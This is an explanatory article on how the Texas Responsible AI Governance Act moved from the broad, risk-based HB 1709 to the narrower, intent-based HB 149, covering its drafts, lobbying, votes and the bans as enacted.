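# The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act: how HB 1709 became HB 149

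## What would HB 1709 have required?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, is a state law on the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025 as House Bill 149 (HB 149), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. HB 149 consists mainly of bans, most of which require proof that a company intended to do what is banned. An earlier bill with the same title, HB 1709, would have gone much further by putting continuing duties on companies whose AI weighs heavily in decisions about people's homes, jobs, credit or medical care. A company could have broken it without meaning any harm. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, wrote both bills.

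### Where the bill came from

Capriglione had already championed HB 4, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which gives Texans rights over the personal data that companies hold about them. In 2023 the state set up an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study how its own agencies used AI, and Capriglione co-chaired it, according to LexBlog's *Texas House Speaker Creates Select Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies* (2024). The council disbanded after sending lawmakers its report in December 2024.

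By then Capriglione also chaired a five-member select committee on AI, which the Speaker of the House, Dade Phelan, had formed on 2 April 2024 and appointed him to lead. The Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report* (2024) summarizes the committee's first hearing, which covered defense, elections and cybersecurity and included differing arguments from industry and advocacy groups. The committee published the witnesses' recommendations without endorsing them. Some testimony concerned unintended harm, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for HB 149 later cited warnings that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias.

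Capriglione and a state senator, Tan Parker, also met with experts in AI, consumer advocacy and technology. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* traces two bills to those meetings, Parker's on government use of AI and Capriglione's HB 1709 on the private sector. Capriglione filed HB 1709 on 23 December 2024, three weeks before the legislative session opened. It would have taken effect on 1 September 2025. In a statement that Texas Scorecard printed, he said he hoped for "a blueprint for responsible AI use that other states and nations can follow."

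### Colorado's act or Europe's?

HB 1709 took a risk-based approach, in which a company's obligations depend on how its system affects people rather than on the technology it uses. The best-known example of this approach is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *Zooming in on AI*, by Ancenys and Van Dyck, describes the Act's four categories, each with its own rules: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems and minimal-risk systems. HB 1709 was simpler. It would have banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on high-risk systems, and left most other AI alone.

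Commentators disagreed about which law the bill was modeled on. The Texas Tribune described it as modeled on the EU act, as did the law firm Orrick in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Meyer's Fortune article, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025), described it as similar to Colorado's AI law and said both arguably owed their approach to Europe. The Tribune also reported that Texas had studied the Colorado law carefully, but dated its signing to May 2025, after Capriglione filed HB 1709. The Colorado law was actually signed on 17 May 2024, seven months before he filed (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

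The core of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as filed in HB 1709, closely follows Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Both bills regulate AI that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", and both require reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". HB 1709 repeats almost word for word the seven items that Colorado requires in an impact assessment and adds an eighth, on cybersecurity.

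Other parts of HB 1709 resemble the EU act and have no counterpart in Colorado's law. Five of the bill's six bans on uses of AI are similar to bans in Article 5 of the EU act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, while Colorado has no list of banned uses. HB 1709 also puts duties on distributors, the firms that resell a system somebody else built, which Colorado does not. Its requirement to withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system resembles the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* and, for those who build systems, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 20 Corrective Actions and Duty of Information*. So the Tribune and Orrick were right about the bans and the recall duties, and Meyer was closer on the rules that would have occupied most companies most of the time. Texas would have been well ahead of Europe, which has since moved its rules for most high-risk systems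 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

### Which systems counted as high-risk

HB 1709 defines a decision as consequential if it has a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to any of thirteen listed items, or on their price or terms. Colorado's list has eight: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. HB 1709 adds criminal justice decisions, residential utilities, transportation, elections, and "constitutionally protected services or products", a phrase it does not define.

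A system is high-risk if it is a substantial factor in such a decision, and here the two states part company. In HB 1709 a factor is substantial only if it passes three tests together:

- someone considers it when making the decision;
- it is likely to alter the outcome;
- it weighs more heavily than any other factor.

Under Colorado's act, a factor counts if it assists in making the decision, could alter the outcome, and comes from an AI system. Any AI prediction or recommendation used as a basis for the decision qualifies. Suppose a lender gives an AI score 30 percent of the weight in a loan decision, and income and existing debts 35 percent each. The score falls under Colorado's act but not HB 1709, even if it determines the outcome of thousands of close cases.

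Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Meyer that companies could escape the Texas bill by having a human rubber-stamp AI recommendations. That might not have worked, because a reviewer who merely approves a recommendation has arguably given it more weight than anything else. It would have been safer for companies to change how much weight they gave the recommendations, or at least how they documented it. Several law-firm summaries missed this issue. The National Law Review's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers*, published after the filing, still described the looser "contributing factor" test from the draft Capriglione had circulated in October.

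It was unclear whether HB 1709 would have covered decisions about job applicants. The bill listed employment among its consequential decisions, and lawyers advised employers to prepare. But a consequential decision had to affect a "consumer", which the bill defined as a Texan acting only in an individual or household context, excluding anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Read strictly, that definition excludes job applicants and leaves the word "employment" in the list with almost no effect. Courts usually avoid such a reading, and the bill also called for broad construction, so an employer would have been unwise to rely on it. Colorado had avoided the problem by defining a consumer as a Colorado resident.

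### What developers, distributors and deployers had to do

HB 1709 would have required the developer, who builds the system, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It defined that as discrimination against a protected group that state or federal law already forbids. Colorado's definition also covers only unlawful discrimination, but it names two forms, differential "treatment or impact". The shorter Texas definition did not specify whether the discrimination had to be intentional, so the answer would have depended on the civil rights law governing the decision.

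Before supplying a high-risk system, the developer must give the deployer, the business that will use it, a written High-Risk Report. This sets out:

- how to use the system and how not to;
- its known limitations, and its measured performance on accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security;
- the foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination;
- a summary of the training data, and the steps taken to check that data for bias;
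- the principles, processes and staff that the deployer's own risk policy should include.

The bill would have required the performance measures to come from a profile that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, wrote for generative AI. That profile is an awkward fit for credit models and hiring scores, which don't generate content.

A developer who has reason to believe that a system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it at once. If the system "presents risks" of algorithmic discrimination and the developer should know it, the developer must also investigate and write to the attorney general. Colorado gives developers up to 90 days to report after they learn that a system has caused discrimination or probably has. HB 1709 has no grace period for reporting and requires a report when there is only a risk of discrimination, which almost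 any system for sorting applicants carries. Developers of generative AI must also keep detailed records of their training data, whereas the EU act, as Meyer noted, requires only summaries. Distributors must also use reasonable care and pull non-compliant systems from the market.

HB 1709 would have placed the heaviest continuing duties on deployers. It required a deployer to adopt a risk management policy before using the system, and to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, known limits and monitoring, as well as any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. A deployer that discovered actual discrimination had to notify the authorities and the affected consumers. As in Colorado, a company that met these duties would have received a rebuttable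 presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

One exemption could have removed much of the impact assessment requirement. A developer that was also the deployer would not have had to produce an assessment unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated business. Colorado's law has a similar clause, but it exempts such a company only from the developer's documentation requirements, not from the assessment. Under HB 1709, a large insurer that built its own pricing model would not have had to write an assessment, while a rival that bought an identical model from a vendor would have had to write one every year.

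### What consumers could learn and contest

HB 1709 would have required a company with a high-risk system "intended to interact with consumers" to tell each consumer, before or during the interaction, that they were dealing with AI, what the system was for, what decision it might make, which factors counted, how its human and automated parts worked together, whom to contact, and what rights the consumer had. The duty would have applied even when the use of AI was obvious, but it would not clearly have covered a system working in the background. Colorado requires notice before any consequential decision in which a high-risk system is a substantial factor, even if the consumer never interacts with the system.

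Consumers may also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording almost exactly matches the EU act's right to explanation, in the European Commission's *Article 86*. HB 1709 adds a right of appeal, which the European article lacks, but does not specify who hears the appeal, by when, or whether a person must review the case. Colorado requires human review where technically feasible and lets people correct wrong data. HB 1709 also limits appeals to decisions with an adverse impact on "health, safety, or fundamental rights", while Colorado generally allows them for any adverse decision.

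### The six bans

| Banned use | What triggers the ban | Nearest ban in the EU act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's decisions | Purpose or effect, with actual or likely significant harm | Article 5(1)(a), nearly identical |
| Social scoring | Intent to determine a score | 5(1)(c), which also requires resulting unfair treatment |
| Identifying a person with biometric data and images gathered from public sources | Purpose | 5(1)(e), on building facial recognition databases |
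| Inferring race, religion, political opinions and similar traits from biometric data | Specific purpose | 5(1)(g) |
| Using a person's race, sex, age, disability or similar traits to distort their behavior | Purpose or effect, with actual or likely harm | 5(1)(b), with a shorter list of traits and a "significant harm" threshold |
| Unlawful sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images | Producing them, helping to produce them, or being capable of it | None |

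Texas Scorecard listed a seventh, on inferring emotions without consent, but the filed text contains no such ban.

The middle column matters most for what came later. Two of the bans apply to systems that have the effect of distorting behavior harmfully, even if their makers did not intend it. The ban on sexual images goes further, since a system violates it merely by being "capable of producing" unlawful material. Most general-purpose image generators could fail that test, even those with strong filters, because a filter makes an output unlikely but not impossible. Scherer, who supported much of the bill, thought this provision raised free-speech concerns.

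The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later added a narrower ban than HB 1709's on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. It covers suppliers of systems intended for that purpose, and of systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. HB 1709 offered no defense based on such safeguards. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the EU ban, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

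### Exemptions and penalties

HB 1709 would have exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, from its whole regulatory chapter. That chapter included the bans, so a small firm could have built a social scoring system without breaching the bill. Under Colorado's narrower exemption, deployers with fewer than 50 employees can skip the risk policy and the impact assessment on certain conditions, but they must still use reasonable care. HB 1709 would also have exempted developers of open-source AI if they published the model's weights and architecture and took reasonable steps to prevent high-risk use, and if nobody deployed the system as high-risk. Companies testing systems in a state-run sandbox would have received partial relief.

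Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill. If the office had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, it could have used a civil investigative demand (a written order to hand over documents) to obtain a company's risk policy and impact assessments. It would have had to give 30 days' notice before suing. It could not have sued a developer or deployer that fixed the problem in that time, documented the fix, changed its policies where necessary and notified the affected consumer where feasible.

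Anyone who missed the deadline to cure a violation would have faced a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. The fine for a banned use or a violation that could not be cured would have been $80,000 to $200,000. Continuing to operate in breach would have added $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The drafting was loose here too, because the fines applied to a "developer or deployer", and HB 1709 defined a deployer as someone who deploys a high-risk system, a category that excluded any system violating the bans. On a literal reading, a business that deployed only a banned system might have faced an injunction but no fine.

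### A tenant-screening score under HB 1709

Suppose a company with 40,000 apartments across Texas screens applicants using a score it buys from a software vendor. The vendor used data on past tenancies to train the score to predict missed rent. Leasing staff also look at income and references, but the score counts most. The company turns down 30 percent of applicants from one racial group and 15 percent of everyone else. Race is not an input, and nobody at either firm wanted the gap.

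The score is a high-risk system under HB 1709 because housing is on the bill's list, a person looking for a home is acting in a household context, and the score outweighs every other factor. The vendor, as developer, must use reasonable care and provide a High-Risk Report that discloses any foreseeable risk of racial discrimination. The apartment company, as deployer, must use reasonable care, have a risk policy and complete a yearly impact assessment. If either firm has measured a racial gap in rejection rates, the assessment should discuss it. But HB 1709 does not require either firm to compare rejection rates by race, and the assessment need only cover what the deployer reasonably knows or can find out.

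A rejected rental applicant would have been in a weaker position. A scoring system used by leasing staff is probably not "intended to interact with consumers", so the company might never have had to disclose it. The applicant could have asked for an explanation and appealed, but would first have had to suspect that a score existed, and then show that losing the apartment affected their health, safety or fundamental rights.

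Whether the 15-point gap is algorithmic discrimination depends on housing law, because HB 1709 contains no test of its own. When Capriglione filed the bill, the leading authority was *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. A statistical gap alone does not prove such a claim. The applicants must show that the score causes the gap. The company can answer that the score serves a legitimate interest, such as predicting unpaid rent, but the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve that interest. If the score predicts missed rent well and no fairer method would do so, the gap is lawful and HB 1709 does not change that. If it predicts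 poorly, or the vendor sells an equally accurate version with half the gap, the gap is unlawful discrimination even if no one intended it.

In that case the company would have to notify the authorities and the affected applicants. The attorney general could give the company notice, and it would then have 30 days to replace or repair the score. It would pay nothing if it did so in time and completed the paperwork. Otherwise, it would face $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. It is unclear under HB 1709 whether one faulty score is a single violation or one for each person rejected. The applicants would receive no compensation under the bill and would have to sue under housing law.

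HB 1709 would also have made cases easier for the attorney general to bring. An apartment company would have violated the bill just by never writing its impact assessment, and the state could have acted without proving that the score had caused anyone to be denied a home because of race.

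## Who opposed the bill, and how did it become HB 149?

In October 2024, before filing the bill, Capriglione emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties and asked for comments by 18 November, as Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reported. The Insurance Council of Texas, a trade group for more than 400 insurers, sent him detailed comments. A coalition of more than 20 free-market groups wrote to state lawmakers opposing the draft. Over the next seven months Capriglione narrowed the text several times, and some of his changes match what these critics had asked for.

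### From the October draft to HB 1709

The October draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, would have covered more systems than HB 1709 but with much lower fines.

| | October draft | HB 1709 as filed | Did the insurers or the coalition ask for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in a high-risk decision | "Contributing factor" | "Substantial factor" | Insurers called the old term vague |
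| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | Coalition objected to compliance costs in general |
| Inferring emotions without consent | Banned | No ban | No |
| Consumer lawsuits | Allowed over banned uses | None | Insurers opposed them |
| Fine for an ordinary uncured violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | No |
| Fine for an uncured banned use or an incurable violation | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | No |

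Replacing "contributing factor" with "substantial factor" probably exempted more systems than any other change. Under the draft, an AI output was a contributing factor if someone intended it to be considered, alone or with other criteria. A credit score that weighed less than the applicant's income in a loan decision would have counted under the draft but not under HB 1709. The insurers had complained that "contributing factor" seemed to imply a test for proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking factor such as a zip code stands in for race. Capriglione also dropped a requirement that deployers have trained people with real authority oversee AI decisions.

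The bill would have given consumers a narrower right to sue than the insurers' opposition suggests. They could have sued only over the banned uses, and a consumer who won could have gotten a court order and legal costs but no damages. Consumers could not have sued an insurer under the bill over a pricing model that discriminated by race unless that use of the model was also banned.

The ban on emotion recognition was much broader. It applied to any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent, whatever its purpose. A general chatbot can guess a writer's mood, so the ban could have covered ordinary products. Capriglione removed similar "capability" wording from two bans on biometric systems, but left it in the ban on sexual images.

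Neither group had asked for higher fines, and the tenfold increase goes in the opposite direction from the other changes. It may have been meant to make up for the loss of consumer lawsuits, but that is a guess. Even where the insurers' requests match the December text, their letter doesn't prove that they caused the changes, since others may have made the same requests in private.

### The case against the bill

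The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reproduces the coalition's letter. Besides R Street, the signatories included Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and think tanks from Minnesota, Oklahoma and Tennessee. They argued that the draft copied Colorado and California and its costs would drive technology investment out of Texas. They noted that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had voiced concerns about his state's law and urged Congress to set a single federal standard.

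The coalition wanted Texas to rely on existing law and look to Utah's "light-touch" framework instead. Grover Norquist, another signatory and the head of Americans for Tax Reform, said in a statement from the group that Utah "often does a much better job of governing" in line with its conservative reputation. But the draft already included a regulatory sandbox, which would have let companies test AI for up to 36 months with some rules waived. Americans for Prosperity later praised the same idea in Utah.

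The signatories also warned that the burden would fall particularly on small businesses and so favor "Big Tech". They were wrong about the legal duties, since the draft, like HB 1709, exempted small businesses, but costs could still have reached small firms indirectly. A large bank buying a scoring tool from an exempt start-up would have needed information about the tool for its own impact assessment, and could have refused to buy without it. Small firms that bought AI from large vendors might have paid more, and a growing company would eventually have lost its exemption. The coalition did not estimate any of these costs.

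Its complaint about "limited open-source protections" was stronger. The draft's exemption lapsed if anyone deployed the system as high-risk. Developers cannot control how others use a model that anyone can download, so a developer could have lost the exemption because a landlord used its free model to screen tenants. HB 1709 made the exemption harder to get by defining open source to require detailed information about the training data, which many developers of freely available models do not publish.

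Oliver Roberts, who co-heads the AI practice at the law firm Holtzman Vogel, attacked the filed bill in January 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025). He objected that HB 1709 would ban social scoring by AI while letting a company do the same thing by other means, which is a fair criticism of the bans. He also called "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" circular, but HB 1709 defines a consequential decision independently, by its effect on the thirteen listed items. He cited the substantial-factor test as evidence that Texas was going further than Colorado, although the Texas test was narrower, and he listed a ban on emotion recognition that Capriglione had already removed.

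Two other critics came from think tanks. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Alphabet and Microsoft help to fund, told Meyer that federal and state antidiscrimination laws already applied to AI, so the bill would add a third layer of regulation. HB 1709 borrowed its definition of discrimination from those laws, but it added a duty to look for discrimination in advance and document the search, which existing law did not generally require.

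Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued that the most advanced language models change almost monthly, so companies would constantly have to rewrite their assessments. HB 1709 required a new assessment only once a year and after a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". Many updates might not increase that risk, but a deployer might have had to test each one to find out.

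The actions of individual technology companies are harder to establish. The Texas Tribune reported that the industry called HB 1709 too broad and burdensome, but did not name the companies. *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), from TCAI, an advocacy group for AI transparency, likewise described "aggressive pushback" from the industry and free-market groups.

Capriglione had opponents who wanted HB 1709 gone, but Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended it, telling Meyer that it was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU act. Scherer thought Capriglione had already conceded too much, though, and wanted a tougher bill, starting with the return of "contributing factor". He said companies had already used the rubber-stamp loophole to escape New York City's law on AI in hiring.

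### HB 149 as filed

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025. On the same day, the House referred HB 1709 to its Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, the last action BillTrack50 lists for that bill. HB 1709 went no further, but it did reach a committee, contrary to the Tribune's report. Capriglione chaired that committee, so he was well placed to decide which of his two bills would advance.

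As introduced, HB 149 has no high-risk category, duty of care, High-Risk Reports or impact assessments. Its bans on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data apply only to government. It bans private companies from developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", but adds that disparate impact alone does not show intent. Its bans on inciting self-harm or crime and on unlawful sexual images also cover private companies, so TCAI overstated the change when it described the bill's key elements as largely limited to government systems.

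Capriglione also dropped the exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers. The coalition had complained on behalf of both groups. They were now directly subject to the bill, although it required far less of everyone.

The filed text looks hurried. It has no section 551.055 or 551.057, it defines "personal data" twice, and it keeps a presumption that companies used "reasonable care" even though it no longer requires them to use it.

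When the House took up the bill in April, Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that it had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of AI. James Czerniawski (2025) of Americans for Prosperity was more specific in written testimony, crediting him with removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" that numerous groups had flagged. Those objections account for the lost duties. The intent standard is harder to trace, because neither the coalition nor the insurers had asked for one. The closest either came was the insurers' worry about proxy discrimination.

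### Virginia's veto and the first hearing

On 24 March Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to HB 1709. Capriglione had filed HB 149 ten days earlier, so the veto could not have caused the rewrite. At the House committee's hearing on 26 March, Czerniawski cited the veto in arguing against HB 149. He quoted Youngkin's warning that Virginia's bill would "turn back the clock on Virginia's economic growth", and Youngkin's argument that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers.

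Czerniawski acknowledged that the Virginia bill resembled HB 1709. HB 149 left out the duties those two bills shared, so the veto was weak evidence against it. But the veto did show Texas Republicans that a governor from their own party was willing to veto a bill like the one Capriglione had just abandoned.

Americans for Prosperity was the only group to testify against HB 149, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the House hearing. The insurers now testified as neutral, as did the Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. The two groups that testified in favor were Cicero Action and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an Austin research institute. David Dunmoyer of the foundation later told the Tribune that the bill gave industry what it wanted, "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape".

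### The political-speech ban and the right to appeal

Unlike HB 1709, HB 149 as filed barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize, "de-boost" or otherwise discriminate against users because of their political speech, even when humans supervised the decision. The ban had exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and intellectual property violations. It would have affected the everyday work of large platforms, which use AI to rank and remove posts.

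Czerniawski argued that this section conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognized that platforms are entitled to editorial discretion. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, however, without striking down the laws at issue. One was a 2021 Texas law restricting how social media companies moderate posts, and a second Texas law of the same kind would have been hard to defend.

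HB 149 also kept a consumer's right to appeal, which HB 1709 had limited to consequential decisions by high-risk systems. Under the new bill, a consumer could appeal any AI decision that harmed their "health, welfare, safety, or fundamental rights" and demand an explanation of it.

The right to appeal was the first provision removed. On 2 April Salman Bhojani, a Democrat on the committee, offered a complete substitute for the bill. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency (2025) adopted it without objection and approved the bill 13–0. A section-by-section summary of the substitute by the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business group that works to limit lawsuits, includes the political-speech ban and a new, explicit bar on private lawsuits, but no right to appeal. The insurers, the coalition and Czerniawski had not asked for that right to be removed, so it is unclear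 who did.

The political-speech ban lasted until the House debate on 22 April, when Capriglione offered an amendment to his own bill. The amendment, published by the Texas Legislature, replaced the section with a ban on AI built or used with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. A platform that removes posts usually has other aims too, such as keeping its advertisers, so the new wording would hardly affect it. The House adopted the amendment 147–0.

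By the Senate hearing on 1 May, Americans for Prosperity had changed its registration from opposed to neutral, and the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for that day includes no opponents. The timing suggests that Czerniawski's objection, or the same objection from others in private, had persuaded Capriglione. TCJL and the Tribune missed the change to the bill and were still describing the political-speech ban as part of it in late May.

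### What the Senate changed

Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, carried the bill in the Senate and chaired the committee that heard it. He told the committee that HB 149 would protect individual rights and privacy while encouraging "the safe advancement of AI technology in Texas", The Dallas Express reported. On 20 May the committee approved a substitute. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the substitute added a requirement that health care providers tell patients about AI used in their care, and it cut the state's new AI council from ten members to seven.

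The substitute also loosened the rules on biometric data. Under the House version, a photo's presence online did not count as consent to capture a person's face data for commercial use. The Senate added an exception for photos that people had made public themselves. It also exempted AI systems for certain purposes, including security, fraud detection and criminal investigation, according to TCJL. Clearview AI, whose software identifies people from photos collected online, had sent a witness to the 1 May hearing. The changes would suit the company, but the witness list does not record what its representative asked for.

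The Texas Legislature's copy of the bill as the House passed it already exempts insurers from the discrimination ban, although TCJL reported that the Senate had exempted both insurers and banks. The Insurance Council had asked for this kind of treatment in its comments on the October draft, arguing that the Department of Insurance already policed unfair discrimination. The Senate added the provision for banks, under which a federally insured bank that follows banking law counts as complying with the ban. No bank or banking association appears on either witness list.

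TCJL itself still objected that the attorney general would enforce the law through "one-off lawsuits" instead of rules that businesses could follow in advance, and that Texas companies might take the blame for AI from foreign developers beyond the reach of Texas courts. It also described a hypothetical employer that was sued for violating an applicant's First Amendment rights after using AI to reject the applicant because of the groups they belonged to. That example is weak because the First Amendment restrains government, not private employers. The concern about a politically ambitious attorney general does not depend on that example.

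Schwertner added three amendments on the Senate floor on 23 May. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, he and Capriglione wrote all five floor amendments adopted in the two chambers. Most of the bargaining therefore probably took place before the debates.

### The votes

LegiScan's *TX HB149* gives these totals:

| Date | Vote | Yes | No | Present, not voting | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | House, preliminary passage | 137 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
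| 23 April | House, final passage | 146 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 May | Senate, final passage | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 May | House, agreeing to the Senate's changes | 121 | 17 | 2 | 10 |

House votes against the bill rose from 3 on 23 April to 17 on 30 May. However, ten members had voted no at the preliminary stage, a day before the April vote, and opposition rose by seven from that count. The bill also lost 25 yes votes between 23 April and 30 May, ten of them because of absences.

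The vote totals do not show who the 17 were or why they voted as they did. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* argued for a no vote, objecting to the cost, the 20 new state employees, and the lack of protection for small businesses and open-source developers, whose exemptions Capriglione had dropped in March. Cost alone is unlikely to explain the extra opposition, because it barely changed. Texas Policy Research cited an official estimate of $25.06 million over two years, and McGinty (2025), in *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session*, put the figure at $24.94 million after the Senate's changes. Some members concerned about privacy may have voted no because of the looser biometric rules. The bill went to Governor Abbott on 2 June.

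## What does HB 149 prohibit, and how is it enforced?

As enacted, *H.B. No. 149* bans five uses of AI for everyone and two more for government bodies. Most of the bans depend on the developer's or deployer's intent, and the intent the state must prove varies by ban.

| Who must obey | Banned conduct | Intent the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer or deployer | AI that incites or encourages self-harm, harm to others or crime | An intentional aim |
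| Any developer or deployer | AI that impairs rights under the US Constitution | Sole intent |
| Any developer or deployer | AI that unlawfully discriminates against a protected class | Intent, which disparate impact alone does not show |
| Any developer or distributor | AI that produces child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| Any developer or distributor | AI that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Intentional development or distribution |
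| Government bodies | Social scoring that could lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, or violate rights | Intent to assign a score |
| Government bodies | Identifying a person without consent from biometric data or publicly available images, where gathering them violates a legal right | Purpose of identifying that person |

### How "sole intent" differs from "intent"

A company violates an "intent" ban if it wants the forbidden result, even if it also wants other things. It violates a "sole intent" ban only if the forbidden result is the only thing it wants. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* explains that under the constitutional-rights ban, which requires sole intent, "the harm just can't be the only reason" for creating or adopting the AI.

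Texas employment law shows how much the word "sole" can matter. An employer may not fire someone for the sole reason that they refused to do something illegal. Dallas Appellate Blog's *Sabine Pilot* (2017) describes a salesman who said a Frito-Lay distributor had fired him for refusing to falsify a delivery record. He lost because he had also missed a deadline to return to work, which gave the distributor a second reason to fire him. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the order was illegal.

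Other Texas employment laws use a looser test, which the Supreme Court of Texas applied in 2023 in *Scott & White Memorial Hospital v. Dawn M. Thompson*, a case about a nurse who was fired after reporting suspected child abuse. She did not have to show that her report was the hospital's only reason for firing her, but she did have to show that the hospital would not have fired her without it. She also lost, because the hospital would have fired her anyway for disclosing a patient's information. These cases are only analogies for HB 149, but they suggest that a second, genuine purpose could defeat a claim that requires proof of sole intent.

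Suppose a company sells an image generator that makes advertisements, landscapes and sexual deepfakes of real people. Even if the company knows that the deepfakes attract many of its customers and is happy about it, it probably does not violate HB 149, because it has other purposes. HB 1709 would have banned the product for being capable of making the deepfakes. An app that only undresses people in photographs is different. Its developer could argue that it also wanted to make money, but a court would probably treat profit as the motive for making deepfakes, not as a separate intent. Otherwise the ban would cover almost no commercial product.

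The ban on violating constitutional rights is even harder to enforce against companies, because the Constitution mainly restrains government. A government body can violate those rights, but it will usually have another purpose, such as security or saving money.

### The bans that require only intent

A lender that uses AI to reject applicants of one race violates the discrimination ban even if it has a second motive, such as reducing defaults. A racial gap in outcomes cannot prove intent by itself, but it could support other evidence, such as an email showing that someone chose a variable to exclude a group. It is less clear whether a company violates the ban if it discovers a gap and keeps using the system, because it may tolerate the gap without wanting it.

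The ban covers only discrimination that other laws already forbid, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that it lets the state act against a system built to discriminate before the system has harmed anyone. The firm also reads HB 149 as excluding employees and job applicants, which is doubtful for the discrimination ban. HB 149's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, but the ban protects any "protected class" and does not use the word "consumer".

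Insurers are exempt from this ban only when providing insurance services, and only if they are subject to insurance laws on unfair practices. The exemption also covers developers whose AI they use. A federally insured bank is protected from the ban only if it follows banking laws, though Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the ban as not applying to financial institutions. Both industries remain subject to the other bans.

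If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager because it was badly trained, the ban on incitement would not apply, since nobody intended that result. The ban on chatbots that hold sexual conversations while imitating children is less clear. The developer must "intentionally develop or distribute" such a system, which could mean intending the sexual conversations or only intending to release the chatbot. Under the second reading, the ban could cover a general chatbot that users had coaxed into such a conversation.

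HB 149's deepfake ban refers to a criminal offense that protects adults as well as minors, although DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the ban as protecting only minors. According to Gollwitzer's *Texas 89th Legislature* (2025), a companion law, SB 441, updated the offense to cover fake sexual media of any person who has not consented.

### Government, health care and biometric data

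The two bans on government use have large gaps. Public universities and hospital districts do not count as governmental entities, so neither ban applies to them. HB 149's definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from photographs and videos. The biometric ban would probably not cover a police department that matched a suspect's picture against driver's license photos, both because of that exclusion and because license photos do not come from a public source.

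A government agency must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, even if that is obvious. The notice must be in plain language, but it can be on a linked web page. Gollwitzer notes that another 2025 law, SB 1964, makes an exception for obvious cases, so an agency that followed only SB 1964 could violate HB 149.

Health care providers must give patients the same notice by the date treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This duty covers any AI used "in relation to" care, so it is broader than the duty in a third law, SB 1188, to disclose AI used in diagnosis. But the notice tells patients they are "interacting" with AI, which is an odd word for software that reads their X-rays, since patients don't use it themselves. HB 149 does not require other private businesses to disclose their use of AI.

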